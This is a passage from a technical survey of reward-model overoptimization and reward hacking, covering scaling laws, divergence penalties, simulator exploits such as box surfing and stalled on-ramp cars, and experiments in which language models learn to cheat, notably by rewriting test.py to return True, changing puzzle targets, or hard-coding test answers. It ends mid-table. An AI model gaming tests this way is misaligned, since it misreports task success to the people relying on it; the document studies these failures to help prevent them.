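A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both, and the pattern held with a second, larger proxy. Two policy sizes are weak evidence that more capable policies are no better at exploiting a reward model. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and warned that the laws might not hold for models that could.

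### What the penalty did

In the runs that tested a divergence penalty, the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. At a given divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, so it acted much like early stopping. Because this widened the gap between the two scores, the researchers left the penalty out of their other runs. The penalty may have removed changes that were irrelevant to reward, so that more of the policy's divergence came from exploiting the proxy's errors.

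Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's built-in limit on moving away from a recent policy was also active in every run, and they did not know why it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The experiment therefore compares an explicit penalty with a milder built-in limit, for one pair of model sizes. It is good evidence that a penalty does not automatically improve the tradeoff between divergence and quality, but other settings could produce a different result.

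The laws also suggest collecting new labels as the policy moves, instead of holding it back. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model at each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by β · d · log k. Both the distance to the peak and its height then grow in proportion to k. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation and expect it to fail once the stages become very short.

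### Overoptimization without new samples

Overoptimization also occurs in training without reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without generating rollouts. The team trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven penalty coefficients. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

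With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. When the penalty was weak, the best result often came after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 2022 law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL. But a curve quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the 2022 law. These data are therefore not evidence that the logarithm in the 2022 law reflects anything specific to reinforcement learning.

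The policies became worse even though training never sampled an exploit and rewarded it. Rafailov and colleagues think this happened because comparisons constrain only a tiny part of the space of possible responses. Suppose the data contain one comparison in which response A is preferred to B, another in which B is preferred to A, and none involving response C. DPO's loss depends only on how the probability of A has changed relative to that of B, so a policy that splits its probability between A and B has the same loss as one that gives nearly all of it to C. In a small artificial environment with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. A rise and fall in quality therefore does not by itself show that a policy has discovered an exploit.

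Unlike in the 2022 experiments, policy size mattered. The 1-billion-parameter model diverged further under the same penalty and started to get worse almost immediately, while the largest model was more resistant. The two findings are compatible because in direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models helped in 2022 too.

### How much divergence the data can support

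A reward model trained on more comparisons should stay accurate further from the reference, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they argue that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The argument assumes that the rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which only a fraction p are suitable answers to any given prompt, and they provide no information about the rewards of other responses. The best of m normal draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so the data can support a gain of at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The budget K also limits the gain to σ√(2K), and the lower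 limit applies. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Under this rule, doubling the number of comparisons justifies only 0.7 nats more divergence, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 justifies about 6.2 nats more. The rule determines how much the divergence budget should grow but not how large it should be, because nobody has measured p for real prompts.

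To test the effect of M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drawn from up to 1,000 user prompts, and evaluated it on 128 other prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this maximum, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M.

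The returns to more data clearly diminish fast, but for the smallest proxy the experiment can't distinguish √log M from log M. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, statistical tests favored √log M. The fit was somewhat looser when random errors changed about a third of the labels. It held up even though the gold scores were not normally distributed on the four prompts the team examined.

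There are two reasons to be careful when applying this law to reinforcement learning. First, the theory explains where gains stop but not why the gold reward falls afterwards. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which equals the average gold reward given everything in the data, and optimizing such a proxy never lowers the expected gold reward. Second, instead of training a policy, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of the same 8,192 samples per prompt, which imitates the best policy under a KL penalty. Unlike training, neither method can reach an exploit through intermediate steps. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and tests with human preferences to future work.

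### Whether the gold reward has a single peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that for best-of-n the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. It can therefore always rise, always fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If the gold reward always rose and then fell, developers could increase n until quality dropped and stop there, but the proof also allows the other three patterns.

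One example shows the usual pattern. The proxy score x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward is proportional to x^12 · (1 − x), scaled so that its maximum is 1. The true reward rises with the proxy score up to about 0.92, then falls to zero at 1. The average true reward is 0.19 for a single sample, peaks at 0.68 for n = 12 or 13 (about 1.6 nats), and falls to 0.03 by n = 1,000 (5.9 nats).

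However, the theorem is stated for every bounded true reward, and it does not hold for all of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 80th and 97th percentiles of proxy score, 1 again above the 99.9th percentile, and 0 everywhere else. The expected true reward is then 0.17 for n = 1, 0.64 for n = 10, 0.14 for n = 100 and almost 1 for n = 10,000, so it has two turning points. The proof applies a rule about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. The expected true reward does have a single peak if the true reward itself rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, as in the example above. A reward model with several separate flaws may not meet that condition, and developers who stop increasing n at the first decline could then miss a higher peak.

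In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring ones. When they reversed it for only the top 5 percent, best-of-n began to perform noticeably worse at about n = 50. This is expected, because the best of 50 responses has a 92 percent chance of being in the top 5 percent. A softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the n responses at random but favors high scores, did about 10 percent better from that point on. Aminian and colleagues likewise find that this softening helps most when the proxy is poor.

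Khalaf and colleagues ran a second experiment that followed the 2022 design with 44-million-parameter proxies. They could avoid the decline by choosing n or the amount of softening well. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was to leave the reference unchanged. Their method for calculating the right setting needs responses with both proxy and true scores, so developers must still measure some true rewards.

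### What smooth averages can hide

The smooth curves in Gao and colleagues' 2022 paper are averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold score can fall and then rise as the number of sampled answers grows. Their example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a 12-million-parameter proxy, was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

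Many abrupt changes of this kind can add up to a smooth law. Suppose each prompt has one exploit that outscores every other response, and a single sample has probability q of being that exploit. Best-of-n picks the exploit whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. Now let q vary across prompts from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, evenly on a logarithmic scale. The best-of-n answer is then an exploit on 9 percent of prompts for n = 100, 31 percent for n = 1,000, 56 percent for n = 10,000 and 80 percent for n = 100,000. Beyond n = 1,000, each tenfold increase in n adds about 24 percentage points to this share and 2.3 nats to the KL divergence. If each exploit reduces the gold score by the same amount, the total loss grows roughly in proportion to KL, as does the −βd² term in the best-of-n law. The law is therefore equally compatible with a proxy that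 gradually loses accuracy and with thousands of distinct exploits that are each discovered abruptly.

In reinforcement learning, using KL as the horizontal axis also hides how suddenly an exploit spreads. Suppose a one-in-a-million exploit goes from 1 percent of responses to 50 percent within a few training steps. KL rises from 0.08 to 6.2 nats at the same time, so the exploit's share plotted against KL climbs in an almost straight line. Only a plot against training steps would show the jump. Gao and colleagues mention that sudden transitions, which other researchers had seen in simulated environments, might break their trends.

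A gold model also can't reveal exploits that work on it. In the riddle, it scored the pothole higher than the correct answer, the sponge. The 2022 gold and proxy models shared the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, so they may well have shared weaknesses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models could keep their results from carrying over to real training. They also note that the design leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. A policy that learned to write answers that merely look good to people could improve on both scores throughout training.

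## Experiments in simulated traffic, medicine and games

In a simulator, researchers can compute the true reward directly, without human labelers or a gold model. They can also watch the policy and see a single exploit appear, instead of inferring it from an average over many prompts. Some of these experiments start from randomly initialized networks and use no reference model. In those experiments, the most surprising strategies can take hundreds of millions of attempts to emerge.

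### Late discoveries in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents with PPO to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. At each time step, the hiders earn 1 point if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents can grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Each episode lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move during the first 40 percent. The agents got no direct reward for using boxes or ramps, but they learned to use both.

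| Strategy | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run away | from the start |
| Hiders build forts from boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers climb into forts with ramps | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away before building | 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the fort on top of a box | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | later still |

These times are rough. Elsewhere the paper puts the locking of ramps at 132 million episodes under its default settings.

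Box surfing depends on a quirk of the simulator. Agents can move themselves whether or not they are touching the ground, and a box moves with an agent that has grabbed it. A seeker can therefore drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grab it and ride it to the fort. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, but surfing appeared after another 270 million episodes.

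Rarity probably explains only part of the delay. While ramps were available, seekers could use them to climb into a fort, so surfing offered little extra reward. It became valuable only after the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. In the earlier plateau derivation, the wait for an exploit grows as its reward advantage shrinks, and here the hiders' learning created that advantage.

The setting also affected how many stages the agents reached. When walls were random, all six stages appeared even with one hider and a fixed number and shape of boxes. Without walls, games with one to three hiders reached only four stages, and games with a single hider reached two. Agents trained with an eighth or a quarter of the default batch size never reached the ramp-locking stage. A developer who looks for exploits in a simplified environment or a small training run could therefore miss some that appear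 at full scale.

In a variant, hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around it, but they pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and boxed them in. This strategy took about 70 billion time steps of training to emerge, with a penalty for hiders who went near a wall after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, it emerged in half the time. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the strategy took twice as long to emerge, and the hiders learned to avoid the penalty by staying near the middle and pushing the seekers with a long box.

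Surfing and trapping both succeed at the game as scored, so whether they are reward exploits depends on what the designers wanted. Hiders also shielded themselves with boxes and ran out of the play area, which was more clearly unwanted. OpenAI, where the team worked, says in its announcement that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. The experiment shows that strategies can appear very late and build on one another, but Baker and colleagues did not measure divergence. A random starting network would also have been a useless reference, because any competent play differs enormously from random movement.

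### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied exploits more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxy rewards across four simulators that differed from the true reward in known ways, and trained policies of many sizes on each proxy.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration counts too little | no | no |
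| Traffic | Lane changes count too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed is measured only near a merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | Health costs count too little | no | no |
| Epidemic | Political costs are left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Smooth flying counts too little | no | no |
| Riverraid | Shooting is penalized | no | no |
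| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | yes | no |

The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp. The policy controls one or more cars among many that follow a standard model of human driving. The true reward favors short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to make their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. Highway traffic then didn't have to slow down, so average speed rose, but the commute of anyone stuck on the ramp grew without limit.

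Suppose 20 cars are on the highway at 30 meters per second and one is on the ramp. If that car stops, the average speed of all 21 is 28.6 meters per second. If it merges and everyone then drives at 28, the average is 28. Stopping gives the higher average here whenever merging would slow traffic by more than about 5 percent.

Not all five failures are equally clear. In the epidemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions before infections were visible, and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This lowered the true reward only because that reward includes a political penalty for acting early. In the glucose simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's risk by giving more insulin, and the true reward fell because Pan and colleagues defined it as the cost of treatment. Some Riverraid agents triggered a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level, which let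 them survive without shooting. This is an obvious exploit, but it is not one of the five because true reward generally rose with network size on that proxy.

#### What the experiments varied

The sudden shifts, which Pan and colleagues call *phase transitions*, occurred between separately trained networks of different sizes. They therefore do not test the plateau-and-rise derivation, which describes change within a single training run.

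Pan and colleagues also varied three other factors, each in a single simulator. In Riverraid, they trained for longer, and true reward rose at first, then fell while proxy reward kept rising. They used the proxy that undervalues smooth flying, under which true reward had not fallen when they varied network size. In the traffic simulator, letting the policy choose its acceleration more finely lowered true reward but left proxy reward about the same. In the epidemic simulator, testing more of the population gave the policy better information but slightly lowered its true reward.

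Of these four changes, only longer training is directly connected to divergence from a starting policy. A larger network may find a better exploit without increasing the KL divergence, which Pan and colleagues did not track. The results therefore support the claim that stronger optimization finds more exploits, but they do not support any particular relation between exploits and divergence.

#### Distance from a trusted policy as an alarm

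Pan and colleagues instead tried to detect problematic policies by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a *trusted policy*, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable behavior. At regular intervals in a rollout, they compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action in the current situation. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which are both symmetric and bounded.

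For the merging car, the trusted policy was a network with a single layer of four units, and the test set contained 7 problematic and 16 acceptable policies. A useful alarm should give a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence did so in 59 of the 112 possible pairs, or 52.7 percent, which is barely better than chance. In the epidemic simulator, the figure was 45.2 percent, slightly worse than chance. On the three other tasks, it was between 74.6 and 88.9 percent.

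Replacing the average distance in a rollout with the range (the largest distance minus the smallest) raised the epidemic result to 88.1 percent for the Hellinger distance. The merging result rose to 71.4 percent, but performance on the other three tasks fell. An average can hide a few unusual decisions among many ordinary ones, which may explain why the range sometimes did better. With so few policies per task, the exact percentages mean little, but they suggest that average action distance is an unreliable sign of an exploit. The results do not show whether penalizing that distance during training would have prevented the exploits.

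### Defining a proxy by its correlation under the reference

Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in several of the same simulators. Their definition of a proxy replaces a much stricter standard from Skalse and colleagues (2022), who called a proxy *unhackable* if no policy change that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a proxy meets this standard only if it is equivalent to the true reward apart from scaling.

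The standard is hard to meet because a proxy can rank every action correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always takes the middle action gets 1 on both. A policy that takes the best action 40 percent of the time and the worst one otherwise gets a higher proxy reward, 1.2, but a lower true reward, 0.8. The proxy is therefore hackable, even though a policy that fully optimizes it always picks the best action.

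Laidlaw and colleagues ask only that the proxy be informative about ordinary behavior. They describe ordinary behavior by the reference policy's *occupancy measure*, which is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits. For a discount factor γ below 1, which gives later steps less weight, the occupancy of state s and action a is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(the policy is in s and takes a at step t), summed over all steps t.

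Standardizing a reward means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken under the reference policy. The proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if the product of the two standardized rewards, averaged over the reference policy's occupancy measure, equals r, where r is positive. This definition allows the proxy to be very wrong in states that the reference policy rarely visits. Earlier attempts limited the error to a fixed amount in every state, so they excluded many realistic exploits.

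A learned reward model can also satisfy the definition. If its mean squared error on the reference's behavior is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε.

A proxy can be reasonable for one reference policy and misleading for another, because its correlation with the true reward depends on the policy. When the reference was trained to copy human driving, higher speed went with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between proxy and true reward on essentially the same task, but they used their own early and fully trained policies and compared whole rollouts instead of individual states.

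### A lower bound on true reward

Let g_proxy be the policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under the reference, and let g_true be the same for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

g_true ≥ (1/r) · [ g_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the policy and the reference. The policy must not visit any state and action that the reference never visits.

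The proof splits the standardized proxy into r times the standardized true reward, plus a remainder. Under the reference, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². Moving from the reference to the policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Huang and colleagues also used for their chi-squared bound. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

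For example, if r is 0.9 and χ² is 1, the remainder can account for up to 0.44 standard deviations of proxy gain. A policy that gains 0.8 on the proxy must therefore gain at least 0.40 in true reward, but a proxy gain of 0.4 doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward. The largest possible proxy gain at this divergence is 1, so the policy must reach at least 44 percent of the maximum to guarantee one. If r were 0.5, it would need to reach 87 percent.

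The bound suggests an objective that training can optimize without knowing the true reward:

average proxy reward − λ · √χ², where λ = σ · √(1 − r²),

and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference. Consider a state that makes up one in a million of the reference's visits. If the policy raises that share to p and changes nothing else, √χ² is about 1,000p. With r at 0.9, the exploit pays only if its proxy reward is more than about 436 standard deviations above average, whatever the value of p. This penalty also works from the first increase in p, when nothing else about the policy has changed. An ordinary KL penalty has almost no effect at that stage.

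The right λ for this guarantee depends on r, which developers cannot calculate without some measurements of the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves on the reference in both rewards, yet no policy makes the bound positive. In such cases, the objective keeps true reward from falling below the reference's level but may leave the policy unchanged.

### How small changes in actions add up

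The usual penalty on language models compares *action distributions*, the probabilities that two policies assign to each action in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no such penalty can offer a guarantee like theirs. For any standard divergence averaged over the steps of a rollout, and any fixed way of scaling it, they construct an environment where some policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

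The construction includes a good state and a bad state that the agent can never leave. At each step in the good state, the reference moves to the bad one with probability 1 − γ, and the new policy doubles that probability. When γ is 0.99, the probability rises from 1 to 2 percent, which adds 0.004 nats of divergence at each such step. Among runs that begin in these two states, the share of discounted time in the bad state rises from one half to two thirds. The proxy rewards the bad state, so this change increases the policy's proxy reward.

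The glucose simulator has a similar problem. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the reference but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. To see how this can happen, suppose the reference's doses vary randomly around a target, and a policy lowers every dose by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each dose adds 0.005 nats of KL divergence. With a dose every five minutes, or 2,016 a week, the total insulin for the week is about 4.5 standard deviations below the reference's usual weekly total.

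A policy that alternates between slightly smaller and slightly larger doses has the same action divergence but leaves the weekly insulin total unchanged. A penalty on actions is therefore the same for both policies, while a penalty on state occupancy mainly discourages the harmful one if the states record accumulated insulin.

Summing the action divergence over a rollout instead of averaging it partly solves the problem. The KL divergence between occupancy measures is at most the discounted sum of the KL divergences between actions, so a strong enough action penalty keeps the policy near familiar states. But it also discourages many harmless changes in actions that would not affect which states the policy visits. The penalty is therefore useful in practice only if some coefficient prevents exploits and still lets the policy improve.

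Laidlaw and colleagues prove that action and occupancy divergences are equal for a language model that writes a single response, and that for KL divergence this also holds token by token, apart from a constant factor. They expect the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but that depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the entire transcript, the KL divergences remain equal even when tools return random results, because the probabilities of those results are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio. An occupancy penalty would differ only if it were computed over something coarser, such as the contents of the file system.

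### Action and occupancy penalties compared

Calculating an occupancy divergence exactly is impossible in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the policy's states and actions from the reference's. A perfect discriminator would output the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies, and the training algorithm subtracts a penalty based on that ratio from the reward.

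The experiments tested penalties in traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators, on a chatbot, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. Standing in a sprinkler makes the robot perceive every tomato as watered, which earns proxy reward but no true reward. For the chatbot, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward, and one with 8 billion supplied the true reward.

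Their glucose task swaps the true and proxy rewards from Pan and colleagues' version. The true reward is now the patient's health, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. This makes the task a much less ambiguous case of reward hacking.

In the three larger simulators, each policy started as a copy of a reference policy trained by imitation. The traffic reference imitated a model of human driving, the epidemic reference a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies, and the glucose reference a conventional insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best coefficient. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

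| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
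| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended far below its reference, even though all of them started from sensible behavior and PPO restrains each update.

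The glucose results are the strongest evidence for occupancy penalties. Action penalties did not improve on the reference at any coefficient, while the best occupancy penalty closed 86 percent of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. In traffic, action penalties worked fairly well. The KL action penalty closed 70 percent of the gap, compared with 84 percent for the best occupancy penalty. A chi-squared penalty on states alone barely improved on the reference. The KL penalty on states had a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand across runs in traffic, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

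Measuring divergence between occupancies rather than actions mattered more than using chi-squared rather than KL. In the epidemic simulation, a KL penalty on state occupancy gave the best result. Chi-squared helped most in the tomato world, but the published table overstates its advantage. The table lists 7.07 for the KL penalty on state occupancy, while the complete results include a score of 7.62 for the same penalty with a smaller coefficient. Two policies trained with chi-squared penalties scored higher than the policy trained on the true reward, so that policy was evidently not optimal.

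#### Sensitivity to the coefficient

Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best coefficient for each method by looking at the true reward, which developers normally cannot do. In their complete results for traffic with a KL penalty on actions, lowering the coefficient from 0.00025 to 0.0001 changed the true reward from −1.33 thousand to −45.72 thousand. Raising it fortyfold, to 0.01, changed the reward only to −2.11 thousand. With the occupancy penalties, the true reward also fell sharply when the coefficient was too low. In traffic it would therefore have been safer to set the coefficient too high, which mostly gives up improvement, than too low, which can lead to a full exploit.

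A weak penalty was sometimes worse than none. In the tomato world, the smallest coefficient for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave a true reward of 0.53, compared with 2.35 without a penalty.

In theory, λ should be proportional to the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. In all four simulators, the best coefficient for the chi-squared occupancy penalty was about 0.2 times that standard deviation. This ratio might be a reasonable first guess elsewhere, but it does not carry over to every setting. For the chatbot, the best coefficient was about 0.001 times the standard deviation.

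In the chatbot experiment, chi-squared's main advantage over KL was reliability. Models trained with chi-squared beat the reference at every coefficient from 0.0008 to 0.08, while those trained with KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. When GPT-4o-mini compared their responses with the reference's, the chi-squared models won a median of 52.8 percent of comparisons and the KL models 51.5 percent. But the worst of the five KL runs won only 11.9 percent, while the worst chi-squared run won 52.0 percent.

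This may not be a fair test of the usual KL penalty. For each sampled response, Laidlaw and colleagues added to the loss the log ratio plus the inverse ratio minus one, the same estimate GRPO uses. If training differentiates this estimate as written, Tang and Munos's result implies that it penalizes the reversed divergence for a single choice, which does little against very rare exploits. The gradient of the chi-squared term does push against large probability ratios, so some of the difference between the two penalties could come from how the researchers implemented the KL penalty.

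The experiments also don't measure whether or when a policy discovered an exploit during training. Laidlaw and colleagues report the true reward of trained policies, so a policy that found the on-ramp trick early and then abandoned it under the penalty would look the same in the table as one that never found it.

### How good the reference has to be

A common objection to divergence penalties is that they help only if the reference is already good, and the theory partly supports this. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, the trained policy's true reward falls short of the best possible by at most the reference's shortfall minus any guaranteed gain, so a poor reference gives a weak guarantee. The bound also excludes improvements that require a state the reference never visits or an action it never takes.

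The quality of the reference also affects whether the theorem applies to a proxy, because the proxy must correlate positively with the true reward under the reference policy. In the merging task, this correlation can be negative when the cars do not drive like people. Agents such as the hide-and-seek players start from random movement, so penalizing divergence from their starting policy would mostly prevent them from learning to play.

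The definition of reward hacking has a related weakness, because it counts a policy as hacking only if its true reward is lower than the reference policy's. An epidemic policy that improved slightly on a disastrous set of government strategies would not count, even if it had rejected much better options in order to raise its proxy reward.

The reference policy's room for improvement varied widely between experiments. In the epidemic experiment, the reference scored −12.26, while a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65. The best penalty closed only 21 percent of that gap. The better strategies may have been too far from the reference's behavior, but the proxy, which leaves out political costs, may also have rewarded the wrong behavior.

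The tomato world was a more favorable case. Laidlaw and colleagues made its reference policy by training on the true reward and then replacing 10 percent of the actions with random ones. A new policy could improve considerably by making fewer random moves, and the reference already visited the states it needed. Making such a reference requires the true reward, so developers who could do it would have little need for a proxy.

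None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reference, because the simulators also differ in their proxies, their dynamics and how hard they are to learn. A direct test would use several references of different quality with the same simulator and proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues used a single reference for each task, so their results show that an imperfect reference can be good enough without establishing how imperfect it can be.

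## Experiments on how language models come to find a loophole

The simulator experiments mostly compared policies after training, or recorded when strategies appeared in agents that began by moving randomly. Language models start reinforcement learning with much more knowledge, and their earlier training may already have made a reward exploit fairly likely. Researchers can raise that starting probability, train the model, and see whether and how soon it learns to use the exploit.

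### Countdown-Code with and without cheating examples

Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO to train eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the arithmetic puzzle from *Countdown-Code*, rewarding them for passing the test and using the right format. Each response had to include both files in full, so a model could change the target or the test in any rollout.

Only two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the arithmetic instead.

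The researchers then added a common preliminary stage, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a correct one. Developers often filter such data by keeping only the solutions that pass the tests, but successful cheats pass too. Of the 15,599 solutions that remained, roughly 190 (about 1.2 percent) were cheats.

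After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But most of the previously resistant models started exploiting the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Cheating rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90 percent during training. In a final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3 percent of puzzles when it always chose its most likely next token and on 85 percent when it sampled normally.

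The effect varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B remained below 20 percent. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in size, architecture and earlier training data matter, but they did not test these separately.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers did check that the cheating examples, rather than fine-tuning in general, were responsible for the cheating. When they removed those examples and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model eventually solved about 78 percent of puzzles honestly.

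Another experiment varied the proportion of examples that showed cheating in a fixed set of 2,000. Three small models all learned to exploit the test when the proportion was 5, 10 or 20 percent, and they learned most slowly at 5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a cheating rate of about 80 percent at every proportion. At 5 percent, Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at a cheating rate of about 19 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 percent. Both reached 45 to 52 percent when 10 or 20 percent of the examples showed cheating.

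The proportion of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a cheating rate below 20 percent after seeing about 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but about 80 percent after seeing 100 among 2,000. The smaller set also contained far fewer correct solutions, so the model may have been worse at arithmetic and able to gain more reward by cheating.

### Why the exploit took different forms

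Two of the models cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's cheating, almost always rewrote test.py to return True. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned through reinforcement learning alone, never touched test.py and instead changed the target in solution.py to a number it could reach. In about 7 percent of its cheats, it also changed the starting numbers.

Khalifa and colleagues show both models trying to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. Qwen2.5-7B tried a few combinations, gave up, replaced the check with one that accepts anything, and submitted an empty expression. Qwen2.5-3B calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 is 175, wrote that the puzzle might contain an error, and set the target to 175. The puzzle does have a solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10, which neither model found.

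Changing the target is a small departure from honest work, because the model has already written an expression and is editing the right file, so it only has to alter one number. Replacing the test requires a different idea, which o4-mini's examples supplied. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught both a tendency to cheat and a particular way to do it. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, and the 7-billion-parameter model never learned to cheat without the examples, so there is no direct comparison of how the same model cheats with and without them.

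Cheating also spread to tasks outside the puzzle. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the researchers showed each model some of the tests. Of the solutions that passed these tests, another language model judged 3 percent to be cheating for the original Qwen2.5-7B and 38 percent after both stages of training. The models usually cheated by hard-coding the expected answers, a method they had not learned from the puzzle. Training on one flawed environment can therefore raise the starting probability of a different exploit in the next.

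### How fine-tuning changes the required divergence

One explanation for these results is that fine-tuning made cheating likely enough for reinforcement learning to find and amplify. A model that copied its fine-tuning data perfectly would cheat 1.2 percent of the time, which would look close to zero on a graph. If each training step covered 32 puzzles with eight rollouts each, as the published settings suggest, 100 steps contained 25,600 rollouts. The table shows what different starting probabilities would mean over those 100 steps if they stayed constant, and how far a policy would have to diverge from the fine-tuned model to cheat 96 percent of the time.

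| Cheating at the start | Expected cheats in 25,600 rollouts | KL needed for 96 percent cheating |
|---|---|---|
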